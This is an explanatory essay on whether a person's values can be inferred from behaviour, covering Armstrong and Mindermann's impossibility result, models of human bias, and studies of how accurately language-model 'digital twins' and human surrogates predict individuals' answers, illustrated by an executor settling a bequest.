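| Executor's decision | Regret if she wanted the family to have it | Regret if she wanted the charity to have it | Worst case |
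|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the family | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything to the charity | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every division has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5, which is half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version from a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a helper does, some reward function gives a regret of at least half the maximum. This is because the regrets under any reward function and its reverse add up to the whole distance between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of them is half that distance or more.

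A real executor would dismiss most reward functions at once, but Ana's behavior gives no grounds for doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that facts about what *is* never establish what *ought* to be without some further assumption. The assumptions needed here, which they call *normative assumptions*, define what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them.

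### Complete knowledge of behavior is not enough

This problem would exist even if no receipts were missing. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. A niece's diary or a box of lost statements would help the executor predict what Ana would do, but the executor would still need to add an assumption to separate her wants from her mistakes.

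Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* illustrates this with a simple agent whose whole program we know. The agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and from then on it presses a different button. Its program is consistent with the switch forcing it to act against its wants, releasing it from a constraint, or changing what it wants.

Ana's cancelled donation raises the same problem. Suppose the executor learns that she cancelled it the day after her brother visited. He may have bullied her, freed her from a duty she had never wanted, or changed her mind. We could know everything she did before and after the visit and still have to decide which of these happened.

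Beliefs are another unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much remains uncertain about an agent's model of the world after we observe its behavior. If Ana believed that her butcher's animals had lived well, her purchases might show neither weakness nor hypocrisy.

Information about how a person reaches decisions may help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants the money, she estimates her chances from her cards and calls because she expects to win, whereas if she wants to flatter him, she estimates them from his confident manner and calls because she expects to lose. She calls in both cases, but an observer who knew how she estimated her chances could tell which motive she had.

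Examining a person's reasoning can separate what they want from their mistakes only if we know what each step refers to. In a program, a variable might be labeled "chance of winning", but a brain has no labels. If we recorded Ana's brain while she chose a chop, somebody would still have to decide which activity was desire and which was habit.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the pair with the shortest program, as Christiano's construction does for whole models of a person, makes the problem worse. Any pair that fits Ana must contain enough information to generate her policy. Once we have a program for the policy, a few more lines turn it into a degenerate account, such as "one point for doing whatever this program does". If the shortest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and those lines take 50 (both invented numbers), the degenerate account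 needs at most 1,000,050 bits.

They expect the sensible account to need many more, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate accounts, which treat Ana as never mistaken or always equally mistaken, take almost no space to write down.

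People also disagree about what a mistake is. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any account of Ana's biases would therefore include judgments that her behavior doesn't determine.

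These claims have quite different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behavior | Proved |
| Regret can reach half the maximum | Proved, using the earlier theorem |
| Degenerate accounts are among the simplest | Proved for a "reasonable" computer language |
| A sensible account and its reverse are about equally simple | Proved for a "reasonable" computer language |
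| Sensible accounts are not among the simplest | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

A language counts as reasonable here if it can briefly express a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward function. The proofs need a condition like this because a language could be designed to express the sensible account of Ana as the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann rely on intuition for what counts as brief, and they note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

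The conjecture is the weakest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. To support it, they would have to show that the sensible account is longer than the shortest program for Ana's behavior, not just that it is long. That program might compute what she wanted and then apply her biases, in which case every degenerate account would contain the sensible one, with a few lines added. They reply in effect that nobody has found a simple route from behavior to a sensible account, despite several thousand years of interest in human rationality, though they accept that this is evidence and not proof.

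The reversed account would cause trouble even if the conjecture were false. The reversed account adds only a couple of minus signs, so the sensible account could be simpler by no more than a few bits. In physics, choosing a theory with two cancelling minus signs would do no harm, because it would make the same predictions as the original, but an executor who chose the reversed account of Ana would do the opposite of what she wanted.

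Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. The account in which Ana wants nothing runs as fast as her policy does, so penalizing slow programs doesn't rule it out. Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the reward function, still allows a degenerate account in which the limited part contains almost nothing.

### Modeling particular mistakes

One reply is to describe a known human failing mathematically and let the program consider it as an explanation for a person's choices. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, giving too much weight to whatever is closest in time. In their simplest example, an outcome d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because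 these feel like $3.44 and $3.23. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100.

"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" describes a program that infers what a simulated walker wants from the route they take to find food. A *naive* walker heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. A *sophisticated* walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs and degrees of impatience, and calculates the probability of each given the path. If the walker is naive, for instance, the café must be worth more to them than the donuts, or they would not have set out for it, but not much more, or they would have walked past the shop.

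Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges in three experiments:

- They showed 120 people one of these paths, after two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café best. People rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation.
- Another 71 people saw a path without that background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences did better than temptation, both with the judges and in the program.
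- A further 50 people saw a walker choose the donut shop twice and the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. A program without a model of impatience inferred a preference for donuts.

The last result is weaker than it looks, because an even split falls within the reported margin of 7 points either way. The first two suggest that people attribute a choice to temptation mainly when they have separate evidence of what the person wants. Ana's nine years of donations might provide such evidence, since few friends would have seen her bank statements.

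The discounting formula, 1/(1 + d), shows how a weak-willed Ana could buy meat every Friday and still sincerely condemn it in a letter written a week earlier. The formula applies only to this version of Ana, and the numbers are invented.

| | Weakness of will | Lip service |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of the meal | 6 | 1 |
| Regret the next day | −10 | 0 |
| Value of buying meat, in the shop | 6 − 10/2 = 1 | 1 |
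| Value of buying meat, a week earlier | 6/8 − 10/9 = −0.36 | 1 |
| Value with no discounting | −4 | 1 |

Both versions of Ana buy the meat, but they would act differently if she could avoid temptation by going to some trouble. If she walked the long way home to avoid the butcher's, with nobody there to impress, that would be evidence of weakness of will, just as the longer route is for the sophisticated walker.

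Even this evidence depends on the normative assumption that Ana really wanted what she valued without discounting, and that the pull of the moment was a mistake. Someone could argue instead that she fully felt what was at stake only in the shop, and that when she wrote the letter, it was easy to give up a meal that was a week away. The formula gives no reason to trust her judgment at one time over the other. The comparison with human judges doesn't settle it either, because it tests whether the program agrees with people, who bring their own normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgment as a standard.

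Recent work covers other kinds of mistakes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates the limits of a person's attention from their behavior. If Ana's donation stopped because she overlooked a renewal notice, a model of attention could treat the lapse as an oversight, on the assumption that people don't want what they merely failed to prevent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error assume people behave in a fixed way, and instead studies people who are still learning. An executor taking this approach might trust Ana's later choices more than her earlier ones. The executor would then see the cancellation as something she had learned, but only if they had already decided that she was improving and not backsliding.

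### Using what people agree on and what they say

Armstrong and Mindermann still see some hope of inferring what people want. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Behavior alone can't justify those judgments, so people must share normative assumptions, which researchers could try to identify and build into a program.

In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, a commenter argued that a few obvious assumptions would be enough to separate what a person wants from their mistakes. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which counts against the theory that he pursues the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong replied that ruling out any one reward function is easy, but that a vast number of simple wrong ones remain, and excluding them all would amount to writing out the right answer by hand.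 The commenter answered that a single test can exclude a great many at once, and they did not settle the matter. Another participant warned that plausible assumptions can also mislead. Suppose a program assumes that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If people are unknowingly making a terrible future more likely, the program will infer that they want that future.

The commenter is right about the absurd theories in Ana's case, since nobody who knew her would think she wanted nothing. But weakness of will and lip service are both ordinary human failings, so shared assumptions about people still leave the executor with the two accounts that have conflicting implications for the charity.

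The same discussion also suggests looking for self-defeating behavior. If someone gives up tokens A and E for B, then swaps B for C and C for A, they have A again but have lost E. That looks like a mistake unless they value trading for its own sake. Ana donated to a charity that helps farm animals and also bought meat from a butcher. This looks wasteful, but it doesn't show which payment was the mistake. If the donations won her friends' approval, she may not have wasted anything.

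To treat Ana's letter as evidence of what she wanted, the executor has to assume that she was sincere and that she knew her own mind. Writing the letter was one more action, and the lip-service account explains it as easily as it explains the shopping. A private diary would make sincerity more likely, but the men who defended photographs they had not chosen were also sincere, and they were wrong about what they had chosen. Ana may also have written "should" to report a moral rule that she accepted but didn't much care about.

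*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann found, and proposes training a program on behavior whose rewards somebody already knows or can label, so that it learns to infer wants directly from behavior. The executor could look for living people who eat meat and say they shouldn't, and ask which of them are weak-willed. But the labels would depend on the normative assumptions of whoever supplies them, and Ana may have differed from the people in the training data.

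### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong responded to his own result with a research agenda for building a utility function from one person's preferences at roughly one moment. It looks for those preferences in how the person thinks. The basic unit is a *partial preference*, a comparison that someone makes in their own mental picture of a situation, changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. If Ana imagined a hen in a cage and then the same hen outside, and minded the first, she had a partial preference. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

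1. Collect partial preferences, including those that brief hypothetical questions would bring out.
2. Give each one a weight for its strength, and extend it to situations the person wasn't thinking about.
3. Apply *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, to raise or lower those weights. Higher levels adjust the levels below them.
4. Add up the results to get a single utility function.

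Suppose Ana's appetite for meat has a weight of 5 and her concern for animals a weight of 4, so her appetite outweighs her concern. If she also wishes her appetite influenced her less, and this meta-preference halves the appetite's weight to 2.5, her concern for animals outweighs it. If she only ever said so to please her friends, she never had the meta-preference, and the weights stay at 5 and 4.

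This improves on the other replies in one respect, because it makes the difference between weakness of will and lip service a fact about what Ana was thinking when she wrote the letters. She may have pictured the animals, or her friends reading the letters. The normative assumption is that such comparisons are her wants, and Armstrong openly presents this as a choice that the facts don't force. Somebody also has to choose how to weigh and combine the preferences. The executor has only her papers, which are indirect evidence of what she pictured.

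Armstrong's agenda permits much less reflection than ten years of philosophy. He keeps the hypothetical questions short because long arguments can create preferences that weren't there before. He would correct wants that rest on false beliefs, but he would leave a selfish person's utility function selfish. He also admits that he hasn't solved the problem that people tend to reject values imposed on them. If a machine had told Ana what she really preferred, she might well have said no, and that refusal would be one of her preferences too.

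Steiner, in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, likes the proposal more than most but thinks it has too many hand-designed parts. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, but eventually succeeded with larger models, more computing power and far less human design. Steiner suspects something similar may be true here, though a large model trained only to predict people wouldn't be enough. Human values belong to a level of description more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A model trained only to predict will tend towards lower levels, and could end up forecasting Ana's movements without any concept of cruelty.

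Steiner also distrusts meta-preferences, because people often state rules for reasoning that would be disastrous to follow. Ana might have written that a good person follows every argument to its conclusion, without imagining where that could lead.

A commenter replied that Steiner was describing the ordinary problem of generalizing from examples, which machine learning has to solve anyway. The commenter proposed that a system find every reasonable generalization, construct cases where they give different results, and ask people about those cases. Steiner answered that "generalizing well" covers different tasks. Predicting Ana's next purchase means continuing a familiar pattern, while predicting her view of something new requires going beyond it. Doing better than flawed examples requires a model of what was wrong with them, which again means separating wants from mistakes. Steiner also doubts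 that people can reliably say what they value, even when prompted, and Ana's executor cannot ask her anyway.

### Whether reflection can supply the assumption

If Ana were alive, the executor could show her the receipts and the letters and ask which she stood by. If we define values by reflection, she wants whatever she would endorse after reflecting well, and whatever she would reject is a mistake. This definition could replace many separate assumptions about impatience, attention and sincerity.

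| Reply | Normative assumption it adds | What a reflecting Ana could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling impatience | The pull of the moment is a mistake | She could say whether she regrets the meals |
| Shared judgments | What most people call a mistake is one | She could reject the common view of her case |
| Believing statements | She was sincere and knew her own mind | She could reread her letters and correct them |
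| Labeled examples | The labels are right, and hold for her | She could label her own behavior |
| Armstrong's agenda | Comparisons in her thinking are her wants | She could say how to weigh them |

The rule is still a normative assumption, and the reflection procedure can introduce others. For example, a calm month without hunger or haste favors the values in Ana's letters, because it removes the conditions in which she bought meat. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values and rationality change with details as small as the order of the questions.

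With this rule, a complete policy would be useful because it would include what Ana would say at the end of the calm month. The executor could read off her verdict without separating her wants from her mistakes. The theorems don't rule this out, because the rule supplies the assumption they require. But no real record contains Ana's answer, so the executor has to predict it with a model. To build that model from her papers, the executor must first decide whether her letters expressed what moved her. If the executor models Ana as weak-willed, the predicted Ana would probably regret the meat and choose the charity. If the executor models her as having paid lip service, the predicted Ana might admit that she had mostly wanted to please her friends, and choose the family. In both cases, the prediction would confirm the assumption the executor used to build the model.

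## Testing a reconstruction against the person's own answers

A model that assumes Ana was weak-willed will predict weak-willed behavior, so its predictions aren't evidence that the assumption is true. The executor can test the model against facts that weren't used to build it. For example, Ana's bank statements name the recipients of 70 gifts. The executor could hide 14 of those names, build the model from everything else, and have it predict who received those 14 gifts. If it gets 10 right, it scores 71%.

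Judging that score requires two more numbers. The first is a *baseline*, the score someone could expect without reading Ana's letters. Family received 60% of the named gifts, so a person who wrote "family" 14 times could expect to get 8 or 9 right. The second is a measure of how consistent Ana was. She might have thrown away the same appeal if it had reached her on another morning, and no model of her lasting concerns could foresee that. Researchers can't measure this for Ana, who is dead, but they can for living people, and they have now run this kind of test on thousands of them.

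### How the test works

Most of these studies test a *digital twin*, which is a language model that receives one person's data and answers new questions as that person would. The procedure has six steps:

1. Ask a person a large number of questions.
2. Hold back some of the answers.
3. Give the model the remaining answers and have it predict the missing ones.
4. Compare the predictions with what the person really said.
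5. Ask the person the held-back questions again, usually two weeks later, and compare the two sets of answers. The result is the person's *test-retest consistency*.
6. Repeat the third and fourth steps with a model that receives less information, such as the person's age, sex and income, or nothing at all.

The last step shows whether the detailed record was worth collecting. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) tests this by building two models of each person in a cross-national survey, one from seven demographic facts and the other from the same facts plus the person's other answers, about 175 in all. Any difference between the two models' scores must come from the extra answers.

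A held-back answer also has to be absent from the rest of the record. If the executor hides a gift to Ana's niece but leaves in the niece's thank-you letter, the model can get the answer from the letter, so a correct prediction doesn't show that it has reconstructed Ana's values.

### What 72% means

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the largest open collection of data for such tests, *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four sessions, which took each person about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to risk and generosity with money. The held-back part consisted of 16 classic experiments on errors of judgment and one task in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price.

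A yes-or-no prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Predictions on a scale earn partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the predicted and actual answers ÷ length of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

Toubia and colleagues report that the twins scored 71.7% on average. People's second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.72%, and the twins reached 87.7% of that human benchmark. Because the scoring gives partial credit, the 81.72% doesn't mean that people gave exactly the same answer that often.

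Dividing by the human benchmark makes sense, because it would be unfair to expect a model to predict answers that the people themselves don't repeat. But the resulting percentage is easy to misread. A program that picked answers at random scored 59.2%, and the same division turns this into 72% of the human benchmark. It is more informative to ask how far the twins got from random guessing towards human consistency:

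(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) = 12.5 / 22.5 = 56%

Human consistency isn't a true ceiling either, because a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose Ana would say "yes" to some question on nine mornings out of ten. Her answers on two mornings would agree 82% of the time, since both would be "yes" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would be "no" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicted "yes" would be right 90% of the time, because it would predict her usual answer, while her second answer varies as much as her first. People may also remember what they said two weeks earlier and repeat it, which would raise the benchmark without making them any easier to predict. A score of 100% on this scale would therefore not mean that the model had captured everything stable about the person.

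### How much of the score comes from the person

Random guessing is a weak baseline, since a language model can already predict a lot about how people in general answer questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured how much the personal record adds. It ran 19 new sub-studies in which people and their twins, built from the Twin-2K-500 answers, answered the same questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, summarise the study's results over 164 outcomes.

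| What the model received | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | |
| The questions, but no facts about the person | 73.4% | 10.5 points |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 1.2 points |
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.2 points |

The model scored 11.9 points above random guessing when given the full record, and 10.5 points above it when given no facts about the person. Demographic facts added 1.2 points, and the remaining 0.2 could be due to chance.

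Accuracy can hide individual differences, so the study also measured correlation, which shows whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers. A correlation of 1 means the two line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.197, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

General knowledge can be surprisingly useful for predicting a person's answers, even to very personal questions. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), researchers showed pairs of life stories to a broad sample of Americans and to the language model GPT-5.4, and asked each which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

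A model may agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply because it picks the majority's favorite, not because it understands them better than they understand each other. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first life to the second. A model that picks the majority's favorite agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because each of them is sometimes in the minority. Any method that reliably tracks the majority will predict a person's answer better, on average, than another person's answer would, but it will still be wrong about everyone in the minority.

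### Two hours of interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that a personal record can add a good deal, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since rewritten with newer models. "Distortion" in the title means statistical errors across a whole sample, such as too little variety in the answers. They recruited a sample of 1,052 adults to match the US population on age, sex, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, starting with "Tell me the story of your life" and following up on their answers. Transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

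The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated all of this. For each person, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 different parts of the record and had it answer 150 of the poll's questions. They removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with each other. In this test, a prediction counted as correct only if it picked the same option as the person. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

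| What the prediction used | Correct | As a share of people's own consistency | Progress from the most common answer to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% | 44% | |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
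| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A paper that published only the third column could truthfully report that a method ignoring the person gets three-quarters of the way to human consistency. The fourth column is a fairer measure, and the detailed records still do better on it. Demographic facts barely helped, but the interview and the survey answers each covered half the distance.

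The abstract of an earlier version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave shares of 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both together and 74% for demographics. The demographics figure has hardly changed since, while the other three have each risen by four to six points.

Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation resembled its own person or people in general. They compared the simulations' answers with those of a model that had no information about anybody. The demographic simulations agreed with this generic model 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Simulations given the interview and the survey answers agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

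This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.2 points in *Funhouse Mirrors*, because the two studies asked for different things. *Funhouse Mirrors* tested many kinds of outcome and gave partial credit, which makes it easier for a bland answer to score well. Park and colleagues tested mostly opinions, using records full of other opinions. They estimate that, even after overlapping questions are removed, the interviews directly state the answers to about one question in ten and provide evidence for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

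*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a similar pattern by varying what the model received before it took a personality test on someone's behalf. A small set of answers closely related to personality worked almost as well as the full record, and demographic facts alone did worse. The record's content seems to matter more than its length. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, the score fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

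Ana's letters contain many opinions about farming, so a model with access to them should predict her view of a new farming law quite well. There is less reason to expect it to predict her bequest, because the bequest involves giving up a large sum of money and nothing in the letters does.

### Choices about money

The games in Park and colleagues' study are closer to the executor's problem. In the *dictator game*, for example, a player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The games involved real money, so generosity had a cost.

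The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. Random guesses were off by 0.39, and predicting the sample's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. When people answered the same questions again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Simulations given demographic facts were off by 0.27, and those given the two-hour interview and the survey answers were off by 0.29, so the interview and survey answers did not make the predictions more accurate than demographic facts did.

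The correlations were worse. Simulations with demographic facts or a short self-description tracked the differences between players with correlations of 0.56 and 0.57, but for those with interviews or survey answers the range was 0.45 to 0.50. People's own choices correlated at 0.90 across the two weeks. The players clearly had stable habits of giving and keeping, so the models can't blame fickle humans for their errors. (The earlier version had put the accuracy for games at 66% of people's own consistency, as Kinzinger and Hartmann report, which was already its weakest result.)

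Park and colleagues attribute the failure to simulated players who choose too rationally, keeping closer than real people do to the options that earn the most. They suggest that interviews may capture people's self-image and stated values but not how those values affect behavior when money is at stake. Ana's letters and her payments to the butcher differ in the same way. The letters give a model her account of herself, and such accounts were little help in predicting what people did in these games.

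The Twin-2K-500 twins also answered more sensibly than the people they represented. One question described a flu that kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did. In a guessing task with one best strategy, the twins always used that strategy, while people used it about 30% of the time. When the researchers tried to influence estimates of the number of African countries in the United Nations by mentioning a high or low number first, 98.8% of the twins gave the right answer.

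Toubia and colleagues wonder whether to think of such twins as "improved" humans. Careful thought might well lead some of the 45% to accept the vaccine, but nothing in the procedure made the twins reflect as those particular people would have. A person's present answer differs from their reflective verdict in ways that need a separate test. The twins also differed from people on questions where neither side is making a mistake. For example, about 45% of the participants supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

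### Right on average and wrong about the person

Some of these results are possible only because a model can score well without distinguishing between people. In an invented example, five people rate their concern for farm animals from 1 to 7, and two models predict their answers.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eva | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | |
| Model 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 93% |
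| Model 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 83% |

Model 1 predicts the same answer for everyone and scores much better than Model 2. Model 2's predictions are always one point too high, but they correctly rank Ana highest and Eva lowest. Subtracting one point from each would make them perfect. No correction of that kind could improve Model 1, because its predictions contain no information about how people differ.

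Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) base their test on this distinction in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*. They consider a researcher who has too few human participants and wants to fill in the missing answers with twins. Known human answers can correct a twin's average error, but twins can reduce the number of people the researcher must question only if they predict who will be above or below the average. Shuffling the twins' answers at random among the participants would leave the average unchanged but remove all the information about individuals.

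Researchers reconstructed 12 behavioral studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and added a study of how political partisans think the other side sees them. Party membership bears directly on that question, so the digital twins should have done well on it. Across the two settings, the twins could reproduce average human effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from those averages. Newer models and fuller records improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers would need to ask.

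In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) ran four experiments with methods popular in the survey industry and answered, "Not in any way we've tried." They published the report through Verasight, a survey company with an obvious interest in that answer, but the academic studies give independent reasons to take it seriously.

Zhang and Ma repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six other models. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so the main result replicated well. For individual questions, however, most correlations between people's answers and their twins' answers were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations *within* a person, across several questions, were much higher, but these can also come from general knowledge about people. If nearly everyone rates kindness above fame, a twin that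 does the same will match the pattern of almost anyone's answers.

The twins also tended to underestimate high answers and overestimate low ones. These errors tended to grow as the person's real answer became more extreme, so twins make unusual people look more ordinary than they are.

Zhang and Ma then asked whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in a twin as in a person. A personality test adds several answers into one score, such as anxiety. That works only if each answer is related to the underlying trait in about the same way for everyone being compared. In one part of their study, the twins' answers fell into roughly the expected groups, but more than half the questions were linked to their group significantly more or less strongly than in people, often more strongly. No comparison between people and twins met the requirement that these links be about equally strong. So a twin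 and its human might get the same anxiety score for different reasons.

Park and colleagues found a related problem in political opinions, which followed general ideology more closely in simulated people than in real ones. The average correlation strength between an attitude and general ideology was 0.26 among their participants and 0.57 in the demographic simulations. In simulations given interview and survey answers, it was still 0.38. A model given Ana's votes for stricter farming rules might place her on the political left and fill in her other views to match, missing any old-fashioned belief she holds in looking after one's own family.

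The test closest to working from letters gave the least encouraging result. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test for each writer. They compared the results with the models' results without posts and with guesses from the general distribution of scores. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions. Predictions were better for people who scored near the middle of each trait, and often poor for people at one or both ends. Longer collections of posts didn't steadily reduce the error.

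When the researchers instead gave GPT-4 a person's actual personality scores, it could give answers that fit them, most clearly for traits such as extraversion. The difficulty was mostly in inferring the person's personality from their writing. GPT-4 and the other models are several generations old, and newer ones may infer more from the same posts. Facebook posts are also more guarded than letters to a sister. Still, the executor shouldn't assume that thirty years of correspondence will work as well as a two-hour interview about exactly the topics a survey covers.

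### Getting more from the same record

The twins may do badly because the record is given to the model in an unhelpful form. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested several forms on the German Socio-Economic Panel, a decades-long survey of the same people. Because it wasn't designed for building twins, it is more like the papers a person happens to leave behind. They predicted 183 withheld answers for each of 500 people, using three models and varying how much of the record each model received.

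The best version was 78.8% accurate, and the highest correlation across people was 0.59, three times the figure in *Funhouse Mirrors*. The panel's questions cover everyday matters such as work, family and household, and many are probably similar to ones the person has already answered. Models did better with the raw list of questions and answers than with a written portrait of the person. More information helped, but less so once a model had the most informative three-quarters of the questions. Letting the models reason before they answered raised the correlation but not the accuracy, another sign that the two measure different things.

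Rewriting the record can slightly improve the accuracy of digital twins built from Twin-2K-500. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model rewrite each person's answers under three headings: who the person is, how they make decisions, and what they value. With 100 people and two small models, this raised accuracy by 1.27 and 1.19 points over the raw answers. Nearly all the gain came from the section on what people value, and telling the model to infer more from the answers added no detectable improvement. The gain also depended largely on the shopping questions, which made up a third of the total score. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 tasks equally, only one of the two improvements was still distinguishable from chance.

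*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) describes a system that goes further by discarding most of the record. The system looked for the parts of a person's answers that predict whether they will buy a product at a given price. It learned from 20 people and 20 products, then made predictions for 30 other people and 20 other products. It kept two themes, restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, and wrote a rule for when each should count. It used only seven of each person's survey answers.

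| What the model received | Correct, first session | Correct, repeat session |
|---|---|---|
| The full set of survey answers | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Evidence on two themes, with a rule for using it | 62.3% | 62.6% |

Seven well-chosen answers gave better predictions than the full record of several hundred, and larger models that read everything did no better than the small model with seven. But the predictions still fell well short of people's own consistency, which was 85% across the two sessions. Random guessing would be right half the time. On a scale from random guessing (0%) to people's own consistency (100%), the new method scores about 35% and the full record about 20%.

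This suggests that the executor should first pick out the papers of Ana's that bear on choices between family and animals, and give them to the model with a reason for including each. But the system could find its seven answers only because it had 400 purchase decisions to learn from. An executor would need a collection of other people's letters and the bequests those people made after careful thought. No such collection exists, so the executor must rely on their own judgment about what matters when selecting papers.

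### Deciding for patients who can't speak

Families and doctors have long made predictions like these without computers. When a patient can't make decisions and has left no clear instructions, a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, decides for them. Under the *substituted-judgment standard*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Like Ana's executor, the surrogate has to work from what they remember and what the patient left behind.

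*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate, and neither were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

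This 68% and the 72.8% for interviews and survey answers come from different questions, so they don't show that a language model knows people better than their families do. The surrogate figure also needs a baseline. If 65% of patients wanted a certain treatment, a stranger who always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time, three points below the relatives. The figure does weaken a common argument for leaving such decisions to relatives, that they know what the patient would want.

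Rid and Wendler proposed helping surrogates with a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical tool that would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. Someone might refuse a treatment for personal reasons, and a prediction from age and sex would not reflect those reasons even if it were right. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) respond by proposing to train a language model on material such as the patient's own writing and past medical decisions, so that the prediction would draw on that patient's values.

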